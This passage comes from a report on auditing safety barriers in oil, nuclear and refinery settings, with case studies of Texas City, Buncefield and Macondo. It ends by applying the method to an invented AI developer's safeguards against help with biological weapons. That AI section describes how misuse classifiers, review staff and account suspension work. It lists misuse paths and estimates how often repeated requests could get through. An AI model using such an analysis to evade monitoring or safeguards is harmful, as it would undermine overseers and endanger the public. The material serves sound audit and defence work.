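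Some work orders for safety-critical equipment also left out the test requirements, such as how quickly a valve had to close, so technicians judged the result for themselves. Two platforms could therefore report the same failure fraction even if one accepted valves that the other would have failed. Knudsen and colleagues also mention emergency shutdown valves with no documented routine for testing whether they closed, which would add nothing to the failure count.

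### One theme on ageing platforms

The six regulators chose one theme, the maintenance of safety-critical barriers on platforms past their design life. They wanted to know how companies were coping with low oil prices, and preferred to audit platforms that had changed owners. Each country ran its own audits in 2017 using a shared set of questions. A typical audit included about three days at the company's offices and three days offshore. Auditors interviewed staff, from senior managers to safety representatives, searched the maintenance database and inspected the platform.

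In the UK, six of the eight companies fell short of an acceptable level of compliance. The regulator thought many of the failings had existed for years before oil prices fell, and that the companies' own checks had missed them or led to no action. It also asked itself why this audit had revealed deficiencies "hidden in plain sight".

The theme helped auditors see problems that would be hard to find by auditing a single barrier. For example, most companies assessed the risk each time they postponed a maintenance job, but did not assess the combined risk of all the postponed jobs. An auditor following one shutdown valve might find only one postponement, with a sensible justification. Auditors also found companies using risk assessments to justify operating with impaired safety equipment, sometimes for years.

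Knudsen and colleagues say that this approach seems to have found more significant failures in safety management than normal inspections do. But it took much more time and preparation, so some of the difference may come from the extra effort. The regulators had chosen old platforms, where they would expect more problems, and they were judging their own method. Apart from the British figure, the findings are mostly described as what "some audits" found, so it is hard to tell how common they were.

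Maintenance of safety-critical equipment remains a problem on some North Sea platforms. In February 2026, the Danish regulator threatened to report the operator of the Harald platform to the police and withdraw its permit (DK Havenergi, 2026). The regulator considered inadequate maintenance a significant risk to the plant and its staff, and set a deadline of 7 August.

### British inspections of one nuclear system

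Nuclear regulators have more formal procedures for following a single system. ONR's *General inspection guide* sets out how Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does this alongside other kinds of inspection:

| | Compliance inspection | Themed inspection | System-based inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A specific legal requirement, such as a condition of the site's licence | A topic that involves several requirements or sites, such as cybersecurity governance | A safety system and what the safety case claims for it |
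| What inspectors examine | Whether the site's arrangements are adequate and staff follow them | How the site or company handles the whole topic | Training, operating limits, instructions, safety devices, maintenance, tests and leaks |
| Usual effort | About half a day | Two to four inspectors | A few days on site, with preparation starting about eight weeks before |
| Main result | How well the site complies | A broader picture of one or more sites | A judgement on whether the system can do its job |

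ONR classes the system-based inspection as a type of themed inspection, but it is much closer to an end-to-end barrier audit. Suppose the safety case for a cooling system claims that two pumps will be available at all times and that an operator can start the second one within ten minutes. Inspectors would inspect the pumps and look for the rule requiring both to be available, the pumps' maintenance and test records, and the operator's instructions and training.

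ONR tells its inspectors that they may find several deficiencies and still judge that the system meets its requirements. This is another reason not to judge a barrier by the number of findings.

ONR says system-based inspections are meant to check how the site implements the safety case, not whether the safety case is valid. Inspectors should report any shortfalls they notice in the safety case, but they do not look for them. If the safety case underestimated how much cooling water the reactor needs, the pumps could meet every requirement and still be too small.

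ONR also confirms the date and the system with the site about eight weeks before the inspection, and sends a plan for agreement two weeks before. As with any announced audit, this notice lets the right staff attend but makes a pass weaker evidence about the systems that ONR did not choose. ONR can partly compensate by inspecting a series of systems over several years, and under its guide, coverage should be planned and consistent.

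### American inspections of the design itself

In the United States, NRC inspectors do check whether the design is right. Under NRC's pilot procedure *Design Bases Inspection (Team)* (2015), a team is to examine 10 to 17 items in two weeks. A component's "design basis" consists of the conditions it must withstand and the functions it must perform in them.

The team first consults the plant's risk model, which estimates how often an accident would damage the reactor core. A component is a candidate if its failure would make core damage at least 30% more frequent. For example, if the model predicts core damage once in 100,000 years, losing the component would have to raise the frequency to about once in 77,000 years or more. Inspectors also consider components that would cut the frequency by at least about 0.5% if they never failed. They can then favour components with little margin, such as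 a pump that barely delivers enough water or a valve that an operator must reach quickly. They can also favour complex components, because a mistake in a complicated design may be repeated in its backup.

Suppose the team chooses an emergency pump that must deliver 100 litres per second after a pipe breaks. The inspectors check the calculation behind that figure, and may do their own. They then compare the required flow with the pump's test results. A pump that delivers 104 litres per second in the test could still fall short in a real accident, because technicians may run the test with a full water tank, while the tank would be nearly empty late in the accident. The lower water level could reduce the flow by more than the 4-litre margin.

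If an operator has to start the pump by hand, the inspectors check whether that can be done in the time the safety analysis allows. They walk the operator's route, consider lighting and heat, and may watch operators respond in a simulator. They also look for repeated repairs that could point to a design fault, and for parts that are past the manufacturer's recommended life. Finally, they examine the pump for problems such as corrosion and missing bolts, and check whether the plant has been recording and correcting its faults.

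As in its older system inspections, the NRC wants the team to focus on what ordinary tests don't fully demonstrate. The work is labour-intensive and covers only a small part of a plant.

### Ten violations at Palisades

In autumn 2014, seven NRC inspectors used an earlier version of this inspection at Palisades, a nuclear plant in Michigan. They chose 20 components that would be important if a large pipe broke and the reactor rapidly lost its cooling water. *Fission Stories #192*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear safety, reports that they found 10 violations, although the owner had more than three months' notice of the visit.

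The group also counted the results for the 15 other plants in NRC's 2014 reports. With Palisades included, inspectors examined 287 components and found 57 violations. Two plants had none. NRC rated all 57 as Green, the least severe of its four levels (Green, White, Yellow and Red).

The Union of Concerned Scientists says nearly 20% of the components "yielded violations", but that figure may be too high, because one component can have several violations. It also argues there is no reason to think the components NRC did not examine were in better condition. That is possible, especially since plants should take the most care of their most important components. However, NRC may have chosen some components because they had little margin, so the others may have fewer faults.

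The counts suggest that plants differ. If every plant had the same underlying rate of violations, the variance of the counts should be close to their average of 3.6. It is about 8.9, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Finding no violations at one plant and ten at another therefore probably reflects a real difference. But some inspection teams may be stricter than others, and a single mistake in a plant's engineering department can lead to several violations.

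More serious findings are rare. According to an NRC official quoted in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), engineering inspections since 2000 had produced over 2,000 findings, most of them Green and several White or Yellow.

*Proposed Transformational Changes to Nuclear Regulatory Commission Engineering Inspections* (Isom, 2018) describes an earlier review in which NRC staff identified 17 findings on engineering or fire protection that were worse than Green in three years of data. NRC itself had found 11 of them. In 7 of those 11 cases, the plant's staff already knew about the problem but had not realised how important it was, so the inspectors' main contribution was to recognise its significance. An auditor who skips a plant's list of known faults to look for new ones could therefore miss some of the most serious problems.

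### The argument over cost

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association, proposed holding these inspections every five years instead of every three and ending the separate team inspections of fire protection. It also wanted plants to assess themselves in place of some NRC inspections. It argued that the choice of components had become repetitive because each plant has only a limited number that matter greatly to risk.

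An NRC working group agreed in part. It proposed ending the separate inspection in which inspectors had returned to the same four or five heat exchangers at a plant every three years. Isom describes the group's main recommendation, a four-year cycle with one comprehensive engineering inspection and a narrower inspection in each of the other three years. The first narrower inspections would cover fire protection, powered valves, and external hazards such as floods and earthquakes. The group expected the changes to save about 16% of inspection resources a year.

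The group also looked for a less demanding substitute in performance indicators, such as the number of temporary modifications or how often emergency power was unavailable. It found no indicator that would reveal hidden design faults, which normal operation seldom exposes.

Self-assessment was more controversial. NRC had tried it in the 1990s, and in 2000 its staff reviewed 23 self-assessments. The savings were smaller than expected, but the staff thought it helped that plants took ownership of the findings. The working group was willing to consider self-assessment again if the industry wrote proper guidance and NRC kept an independent check. Critics said that plant staff would be biased in choosing what to examine and that NRC was better at finding design problems.

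The NRC official quoted in Nuclear Plant Journal supported the narrower inspections but opposed doing the comprehensive one less often. The official said that plants routinely assess themselves before an NRC inspection and that inspectors still find problems the plants missed. This is good evidence against letting plants replace the inspectors, but weaker evidence against a four-year cycle. If only the comprehensive inspection could find a certain fault, and always did, the fault would stay hidden for an average of two years instead of one and a half. Whether the extra half year matters depends on the fault, and the narrower inspections might find some faults sooner.

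### From findings to accidents prevented

None of these records shows how many accidents the inspections prevented. The working group says that some Green findings would have become more serious if the component had failed before NRC found the problem. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

Counting accidents does not help much either, because major accidents are so rare. The Auditor General noted that there had been none in PSA's area of responsibility since 1985, a period of about 33 years. If major accidents happened at random once every 20 years on average, the chance of having none in 33 years would be 19%. If good supervision halved the rate to once every 40 years, the chance would be 44%. The record is therefore reasonably consistent with either rate.

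Norway's ministry judged the effect of the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) largely by what companies told the PSA at annual meetings. The Auditor General considered this inadequate, and the minister agreed.

A rough calculation can at least show what a finding might be worth. Suppose inspectors find a broken valve that would otherwise have stayed broken for three years. The plant needs the valve once in 1,000 years, and the other barriers on the same path fail 1% of the time. The chance that the inspection prevented an accident is

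3 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 33,000. With 2,000 such findings, inspectors would expect to prevent 0.06 accidents, which could still be worthwhile if the accident were a nuclear meltdown. If the same fault had also disabled the other barriers, the chance would be 0.003, so that one finding would be worth as much as 100 of the others.

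## What three accident investigations say about audits

Major accidents are too rare for useful statistics, but investigators study each one in far more detail than an inspector can study a working plant. The American investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery took nearly two years, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The British investigation of the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot took over four years. Investigators could work out which barriers had failed and, in some cases, what auditors had reported beforehand. But they knew where to look, so any claim about what a different audit would have found is a judgement made with hindsight.

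### Known faults at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

Several instruments should have warned the operators, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they failed. The main level transmitter showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, because nobody had calibrated it for that liquid at its operating temperature. A separate high-level alarm had worn parts and did not sound. The sight glass, through which operators could have seen the level directly, was too dirty to use. The drum that received the overflow had its own alarm, but the alarm's float was damaged.

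Technicians often tested the drum's alarm by pushing the float with a rod. This could damage the float, and it hid the defect that probably kept the alarm from sounding on the day of the accident. An auditor who followed the level alarms from end to end would have had a good chance of finding at least one of these faults, even just by looking at the sight glass.

But the auditor might never have chosen those alarms. The refinery's 1993 hazard analysis listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, but the refinery left them off its list of critical instruments. The transmitter had no maintenance history for the five years before the accident. To reach these neglected instruments, an auditor would have had to start from the hazard analysis instead of the critical list. A separate safety review had concluded that overfilling was not a credible scenario, because the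 tower had a level transmitter and an alarm.

A management-system review could also have found serious problems if the reviewers had read the records closely. In September 2004, staff filled in a change form for an office trailer near the tower. They correctly answered that it would stand within 350 feet of hazardous equipment, which meant they had to analyse the danger to the people inside. Nobody on the team knew how to do this analysis, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. A reviewer who only counted completed forms would not have noticed that the analysis was missing.

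Early in 2005, contractors and staff put nine more trailers in the same area without any change form, so no sample of forms could have revealed them. A reviewer would have had to walk round the plant and ask for the paperwork behind each trailer. The maintenance records had a similar problem, because staff could close a job in the computer system without doing the work.

BP knew before the accident that the refinery was in poor condition. From 2002 it commissioned a series of audits and studies that revealed serious safety problems, CBS News reported. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, auditors in 2003 called the condition of the refinery's infrastructure and assets "poor", and a 2004 review of audits found "systemic underlying issues". By 2005 the recorded key risks included "Texas City kills someone". The investigators concluded that many of the problems behind the accident had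 already appeared in BP's internal audits, reports and investigations (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

These auditors had evidently looked beyond the paperwork. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said that process-safety audits and other risk information had either never reached BP's top managers and directors or had brought no response from them (Claims Journal, 2007). Another audit of either kind might have had the same result. The best argument for an end-to-end audit here is that its findings would have been more specific. A technician can recalibrate a transmitter in a day, while fixing poor infrastructure needs a budget and is easier to postpone. But this is speculation, and BP's managers might have postponed the small repairs too.

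### The Baker Panel's five refineries

At the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former U.S. Secretary of State, to examine all five of its American refineries. Its members included Nancy Leveson, a critic of linear accident models. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, visited the refineries, interviewed managers, surveyed the workforce and had technical consultants review process safety at each site.

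The Baker Panel found that BP had internal standards for critical alarms, emergency shutdown devices and equipment inspections, but no system that ensured refineries complied with them on time. A reviewer who checked only whether the standards existed would have rated BP too highly.

BP had also confused personal safety with process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP's injury rates had improved, and its managers took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the federal workplace regulator had also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

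The five refineries also provide some evidence on how far an auditor can generalise from one site to others. The Baker Panel concluded that each refinery had its own process-safety culture, and that some of these cultures were far better than others. Workers at Cherry Point, in Washington State, had an open and trusting environment, which BP had not established at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. A good result at Cherry Point would therefore have been weak evidence about Texas City. But all five had significant weaknesses, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice, so an auditor who found these at one site would have had reason to look for them at the others.

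The panel did its assessment in 2006, after BP had begun to make changes, and its terms of reference excluded investigating the causes of the explosion. Its findings describe how BP managed safety in general and can't show which weakness led to the deaths.

### A missing padlock at Buncefield

Buncefield, north of London, was the fifth-largest fuel distribution site in the UK. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began to deliver petrol to the site's Tank 912. The tank had a gauge that displayed the level in the control room and triggered three alarms as the petrol rose. It also had an independent high-level switch, which was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

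At 3.05 the next morning, the gauge stuck at a reading below all three alarm levels. The switch did not respond either, and by 5.37 petrol was spilling out of vents in the roof. The vapour exploded just after 6.00, injuring over 40 people but killing nobody, partly because it was early on Sunday. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) estimates the cost at more than £1 billion and calls the explosion the UK's most costly industrial accident.

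In *Buncefield*, investigators from the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive explained the causes. The two bodies together form the COMAH Competent Authority, which published the report and is named after the regulations on major accident hazards that it enforces. Inside the tank, a deck floated on the petrol. If the deck rose too far, it would lift a weight hanging from the switch. This would raise a magnet and set off the alarm and shutdown. To test the switch without filling the tank, a technician raised a lever that had the same effect.

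The lever could also go down, because the manufacturer had designed the switch so that other installations could use it to detect low levels. On Tank 912, the lower position served no purpose and disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle, but the contractor had installed the switch without one. After a test, the lever could fall, or someone could leave it in the wrong position.

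In an earlier design, a slot held the handle in place and the padlock only added security. When the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, replaced the handle with a lever, the padlock became essential. TAV's instructions told users to relock the lever after a test, but did not explain that the switch could fail if they forgot.

The fault passed through several companies before it reached the tank. The right-hand column lists suggested points where an end-to-end auditor might have found it, though these are much easier to identify now that we know about the padlock.

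| Stage | What happened | What an auditor could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Design | TAV did not subject its design changes to a rigorous review | What happens if the lever drops? |
| Supply | TAV did not ask what the switch was for, and Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor, did not obtain the information it needed | Can the contractor explain how this switch could fail? |
| Installation, July 2004 | Motherwell left off the padlock because its staff apparently thought it only prevented tampering | Does the installed switch match the manufacturer's instructions? |
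| Change control | The site did not assess the change, although its own safety report required this for critical equipment | Who checked that the new switch worked in the same way as the old one? |
| Testing | Raising the lever activated the alarm, but technicians then left the lever unsecured | In what position does the technician leave the lever? |
| Staff understanding | Nobody at the site knew that the padlock had to go back on | What is the hole in the lever for? |

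Even so, an auditor could have missed the fault. Someone who watched a test would have seen the alarm work, and Motherwell's highly experienced staff had a plausible explanation for the missing padlock. The most reliable check would have been to leave the lever as the technician left it and lift the weight itself, as the floating deck would have done, but this would have required access to the inside of the tank. It would have been more practical to ask TAV what the padlock was for.

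### What Buncefield's auditors had checked

An independent audit of the depot in 2004 warned that the staff who supervised contractors needed to be competent for that job, and that the site might need to hire specialists for high-risk contracts. This management finding was relevant to the switch, because a specialist overseeing Motherwell might have questioned the missing padlock. The site appears to have done little or nothing in response. Its evaluation of contractors covered personal protection but not technical ability, and IChemE points out that the maintenance contractor had scored well on it.

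According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the audits and monitoring checked whether systems were in place, but not how good they were, whether anyone used them or whether they worked. SHP's *Buncefield five await penalty fate* reported that Bob Woodward, the lead investigator, also criticised the operator for relying on audits that concentrated on personal safety. BP had made the same mistake in America.

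A better management-system review could also have found the problem. The site's safety manual came from the head office of Total, which ran the site day to day. The COMAH Competent Authority believes the accident might well not have happened if the site had followed that manual. A reviewer who asked to see the assessment for the new switch would have learned that there was none. But the reviewer would have needed to know about the switch and choose it from all the recent changes at the site.

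The gauge's failure was easier to discover. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not record these failures in the defect log, so a reviewer who relied on the log would have missed them. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauges were unreliable. The supervisors also used an alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full. An auditor who spent a shift in the control room would probably have noticed the clock and asked about it.

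The auditor could also have asked to test the red emergency "stop" button on the supervisors' screen. It was supposed to close the valves beside every tank, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but Motherwell maintained the gauge and had supplied and installed the switch. Management never considered the implications of both being unreliable. The gauge kept sticking and the switch was often out of action, so staff needed each device more because of the other's faults. The site had used Tank 911, another busy petrol tank, for at least nine months without a working switch. An auditor who judged each device separately could have underestimated the danger.

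A perfect audit of the switch would also have missed the faults in the walls round the tanks, which were meant to contain a spill. The walls leaked at the joints and where pipes passed through them, so fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. Staff had seen some of the joints leak before the accident, yet the operator claimed in its safety report that the walls met industry codes. A reader could have disproved this by looking at the detailed design.

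Less is public about what the regulators themselves had checked. *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), the Buncefield Accimap and Tripod teams' notes from a workshop that year, tentatively suggests that the Health and Safety Executive had not finished assessing the site's safety report more than two years after receiving it. The independent board that oversaw the investigation wrote a 77-page report on the regulators' work, with 38 recommendations. That report was still unpublished in 2011, when a lawyer who had represented Total called for its release, according to SHP's *SHE11* (2011). The Health and Safety Executive now lists it among the documents in the National Archives.

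### Several failures on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the drilling crew. Safety+Health's *BP releases Deepwater Horizon inspection report* summarises the series of failures described by BP's internal investigation. The cement in the well did not keep the oil and gas out. BP and Transocean staff accepted a pressure test that had not shown the well was sealed. The crew did not notice in time that oil and gas were entering the well, and the fire and gas system did not stop the gas from igniting. The blowout preventer, the valve assembly on the seabed, did not seal the well.

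The pressure test could have shown the crew that the cement had failed. In a negative pressure test, the crew reduces the pressure inside the well to see whether anything flows in from outside. If pressure builds up again or fluid keeps flowing, the crew should assume that the well may not be sealed. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, found that the companies went ahead even though repeated tests had indicated that the cement was not an effective barrier. BP's leaders on the rig accepted "facially implausible explanations" for the results, according to *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit*, Bartlit Beck's summary of the chief counsel's findings.

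When a barrier exists only at the end of a job, as this cement did, an early audit has to examine the preparations for installing and testing it. According to BTW Media, the chief counsel found that BP's written plans contained almost no instructions for doing or interpreting the test, that neither of BP's leaders on the rig had calculated the expected pressures, and that Transocean did not formally train its staff in such tests. An end-to-end auditor who asked what reading would make the crew stop might have discovered these gaps. A reviewer of training and procedures might have found them too, but only by checking for this particular test, because a record of general training in well control would have looked reassuring.

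The test may also have damaged the barrier. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concluded that some foamed cement may have remained at the bottom of the well by mistake and would not have been strong enough to resist crushing during the test. Pushing a float with a rod at Texas City and moving an unsecured lever at Buncefield carried similar risks. Auditors should therefore ask both whether the equipment passed the test and what condition the test left it in.

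If an auditor had followed the blowout preventer from its design to its maintenance records a month earlier and found nothing wrong, that would have been useful. But the auditor would have learned nothing about the cement or how staff would interpret the pressure test. A person or an automatic system must also close a working preventer in time. Any gas already above the preventer could still have reached the rig.

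The misread test may also have made the later failure more likely, because a crew that believes it has proved the well is sealed has less reason to watch for gas. SINTEF's researchers saw this kind of dependence at Macondo, where each defence relied on the next.

BP's organisation may have weakened several defences at once. The company had reorganised its engineers early in 2010, and the leader of the well team complained to his supervisor that "paranoia" among engineering leaders was "driving chaos" and asked, "What is my authority?" Bartlit Beck notes that virtually all the decisions the chief counsel considered risky were made by the people responsible for the well in the weeks before the blowout, when the reorganisation appears to have affected decision-making. The timing doesn't prove that the reorganisation caused any particular decision.

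An auditor who concentrated on equipment would probably not have looked at the reorganisation. A management-system review could have asked whether BP had assessed its effect on safety, as Norway's regulator expects companies to do when they change staffing or responsibilities. The same problem had arisen earlier at BP's Texas City refinery, which had generally not assessed the safety effects of reorganisations and budget cuts. The third volume of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) also covers subjects beyond the hardware, such as human factors, corporate governance and safety culture, under the heading "Moving Beyond the Blowout Preventer".

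Auditors had found at least one serious weakness before the accident. Ships and Oil's *Deepwater Horizon Part 3* reports that auditors had recently judged much of the electrical equipment in the rig's hazardous areas substandard. Such equipment is supposed to be unable to ignite gas. Transocean had not labelled the equipment, so it could not track which items were safe to use there. But the gas may have ignited somewhere else, since BP's investigators said it entered the engine rooms through the ventilation. If so, repairing everything the auditors found would not have prevented the explosion, because the gas cloud was large enough to reach equipment they had no reason to include in their audits.

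### Learning only from failures

Hindsight makes the right audit look easier than it was. Suppose a site has 40 important barriers, of which 8 have serious faults, and one of those 8 will later fail in an accident. An auditor with time to examine 3 barriers, chosen at random, has only a 7.5% chance of including the one that will matter. But the chance of finding at least one faulty barrier is about 50%:

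1 − (32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38) = 0.498

It is therefore unfair to criticise an auditor for choosing the wrong barrier, but reasonable to expect a few barrier audits at a badly neglected site to find a fault. One unit at Texas City had enough broken instruments to make this likely. The fault in the Buncefield switch was much better hidden.

A second problem is that accident investigations cover only failures. If an audit leads a company to fit a padlock that prevents a tank from overflowing, there is no accident to investigate. Suppose 900 sites have management-system reviews and 100 have end-to-end barrier audits, and every site has a 1% chance of a major accident. On average, nine accidents will happen at sites with reviews and one at a site with barrier audits. Anyone who read only the ten investigations might conclude that reviews are far worse, although in this example the two work equally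 well.

The faults that investigators find may also be common at sites that never have an accident. Many other users of TAV's switch had also left off the padlock, for the same reason, and fitted it only after Buncefield. Their tanks did not explode, perhaps because their gauges worked or their staff stopped the filling in time. Leaving off the padlock was still dangerous, but an auditor who found it missing could not have concluded from this that an explosion was likely.

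Investigators also influence one another. The COMAH Competent Authority noted that Buncefield shared features with the 1998 gas explosion at Longford in Australia, such as poor communication between shifts, a lack of engineers on site and failure to manage changes. It also compared Buncefield with Texas City. These problems may well recur in the reports because they cause accidents, but they may also recur because investigators have learned to look for them and any large site would have some of them.

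The Baker Panel's work is a partial remedy, because it used the same methods at Texas City and at four refineries where that accident had not happened. It found weaknesses at all five, which suggests that such weaknesses alone do not show where an explosion will happen. But all five belonged to one company, and the panel knew where the explosion had been.

A better study would match each site that had an accident with several similar sites that did not, and compare the audits each had received before the accident. Medical researchers use this design, called a case-control study, for rare diseases. The people classifying the audit reports should not know which sites had accidents. Regulators probably hold many of the records, but the study would have to cover several countries and decades to include enough accidents.

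## How an audit of one AI safeguard would run

AI developers already have measures that resemble industrial barriers. For example, a company worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon may run software that recognises dangerous requests and employ staff who suspend the accounts that send them. Researchers have proposed drawing bow-tie diagrams of AI safeguards and auditing those safeguards, but mostly in separate works.

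### Diagrams and audits proposed for AI

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. It recommended that AI companies try bow-ties, which are simple and focus attention on controls. It credited Chin with an AI bow-tie from 2022.

In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, a developer limits how much each customer can use a model. If someone gets around the limits, automated alerts flag the unusual usage, staff review it and the developer suspends the account. Koessler and Schuett list these as three controls. Under the stricter rules of the process industries, they are one barrier with parts that detect, decide and act, so a developer that counted three barriers would overestimate its protection.

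Koessler and Schuett include audits, along with maintenance and training, among the activities that keep controls effective. They also see limits to bow-tie diagrams, which ignore interactions between controls and often record what people already know. Some of the diagrams would also be useful to an attacker.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch a bow-tie for the loss of human control over an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. Their prevention barriers include red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and tools for seeing what happens inside a model. Neither is a complete barrier, because someone must act on the results to prevent harm. Touzet and colleagues also suggest that independent experts audit developers' risk modelling and that regulators then compare the modelling with limits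 set in advance.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues come closer to a barrier audit in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), although they use fault trees and event trees instead of bow-ties. They want developers to set "key control indicators", measurable signs of how well safeguards work. One could be the number of conversations a month in which users get past the safeguards. Once a model reaches a certain level of capability, the indicator must meet a threshold, and a developer that can't meet it must pause development. Independent auditors would test whether the safeguards work and are sufficient.

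Such a threshold is much like a Norwegian performance requirement, but it can cover several safeguards with one number. An auditor would still need separate requirements for the software and the staff in order to tell which had failed.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions bow-ties only as one of several standard techniques and deliberately proposes no solutions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls for outside auditors to examine a developer's practices as a whole, and warns that an auditor who judges one component in isolation may draw the wrong conclusion about the organisation. An end-to-end audit partly avoids this problem by also examining the staff and decisions behind the safeguard, but it reveals little about other safeguards.

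In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), people who build AI agents were able to fill in a bow-tie when asked. They chose a risk, put it in the centre and added causes, controls and consequences. The interviewers also asked them what difficulties their teams had met with each preventive control. Participants had to choose a risk they had already tried to reduce, so the exercise could not reveal one that everyone had neglected.

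### A bow-tie for help with biological weapons

Suppose a developer sells access to a model through a chat app, a connection to other companies' software and a cloud partner. The developer, its safeguard and all their figures are invented.

The hazard is the model's ability to give help with biological weapons that makes success much more likely than textbooks and search engines would. The top event is the model giving this help to someone who wants to make such a weapon. The consequences are an attempted attack and, at worst, an epidemic.

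Four threats could lead to the top event:

- A member of the public asks for help, openly or under a pretext.
- Someone misuses the account of a customer with an exemption, such as a vaccine laboratory.
- A thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs it elsewhere.
- An employee misuses an internal version that has fewer safeguards.

On the first path, the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate safeguard blocks those the model would have answered. Identity checks are the barrier on the second path, computer security on the third, and internal access controls on the fourth. After the top event, the developer could still find the conversation in its records and alert the authorities. Suppliers of genetic material might refuse an order, and health services might contain an outbreak, but the developer controls neither.

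The developer could also reduce the hazard itself by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes this as a way of limiting the model's capabilities. In Norwegian terms it would be a safe and robust solution, not a barrier. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that filtering may keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but note that filters make mistakes. They are more doubtful about removing knowledge after training, because determined users can often restore it.

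The auditor chooses the separate safeguard on the first path. This safeguard relies on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, here dangerous and harmless.

| Barrier element | Performance requirement | Performance-influencing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: classifiers | Block 95% of dangerous requests in an independent test, and no more than 1% of legitimate biology questions; if the classifiers stop running, the model stops answering | Quality of training examples, languages covered |
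| Technical: logging | Record every blocked request, with the account and software version, within one minute | Storage limits, privacy settings |
| Organisational: reviewers on call | One trained reviewer on duty at all times, and a biology specialist available within an hour | Staffing, shift length, turnover |
| Operational: triage | Read each high-priority alert within 30 minutes and judge at least 90% of test cases correctly | Number of false alarms, quality of guidance |
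| Operational: account suspension | Suspend the account in every product within 10 minutes of confirming an alert | Authority to act against large customers |

Without the limit on blocking legitimate questions, a developer could meet the 95% target by blocking all biology questions. Customers would then ask for exemptions, and each exemption would leave a gap in the safeguard.

Like the two ways of triggering the gas shutdown, blocking and suspension are not independent, because the reviewers learn only of requests the classifiers have flagged.

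False alarms could overwhelm the reviewers. If users have 10 million conversations a day and the classifiers wrongly flag one in 1,000, there would be 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, a reviewer could read 96 in an eight-hour shift, so the developer would need more than 100 shifts a day. In practice the developer's software would pass only the most serious alerts to people, so the auditor has to check how the software selects them.

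### Nine steps from the claim to the open faults

The auditor starts with what the developer claims about the risk and ends with the faults it already knows about.

| Step | Evidence | Access needed | A result that would fail the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk claim | The risk assessment and the bow-tie | Confidential documents, interviews with their authors | The claim is too vague for anyone to test |
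| 2. Design basis | The analysis linking the claim to the performance requirements | The risk model and its assumptions about attackers | The safeguard could meet every requirement and the claim would still be false |
| 3. Coverage | Lists of all products and customer exemptions | Billing records, traffic records and contracts | One product runs without the classifiers |
| 4. Production configuration | The software versions and settings in live use | A supervised view of the live system, ordinary accounts | The live settings are looser than the tested ones |
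| 5. Independent tests | Results on requests that the developer has not seen | Every product, vetted biology specialists, a secure workplace | The classifiers block 80% of dangerous requests |
| 6. Past alerts | A random sample, with times and decisions | Conversation records without customers' names | Reviewers closed serious alerts unread |
| 7. Staff drill | The timed response to a test alert | Permission from a senior manager who keeps it secret | Suspension takes four hours |
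| 8. Recent changes | All changes to models, classifiers, settings and staffing | Change records, interviews with engineers | A new model went live on the strength of tests of the old one |
| 9. Open faults | Internal fault lists, red-team results and outside reports | The complete lists, including closed items | A known weakness is still open after its deadline |

### Does the claim follow from the requirements?

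A claim such as "our safeguards reduce biological risk to an acceptable level" is too vague for an auditor to test. Suppose the developer instead claims that a person without specialist training who tries to get dangerous help from one account will succeed less than 5% of the time. The auditor can check whether the performance requirements support that claim.

A reviewer has 30 minutes to read an alert and 10 minutes to suspend the account, and someone who sends a request every two minutes can make about 20 in those 40 minutes. If the classifiers have a 95% chance of blocking each request, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. If the software locked the account automatically after three blocked requests, that chance would fall to 14%. To bring it below 5%, the classifiers would also have to block about 98.3% of requests.

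The 64% figure is rough. It may be too high, because one answer may not amount to serious help, or too low, because a person may learn from each refusal. Even so, the auditor has found a serious weakness before testing any software.

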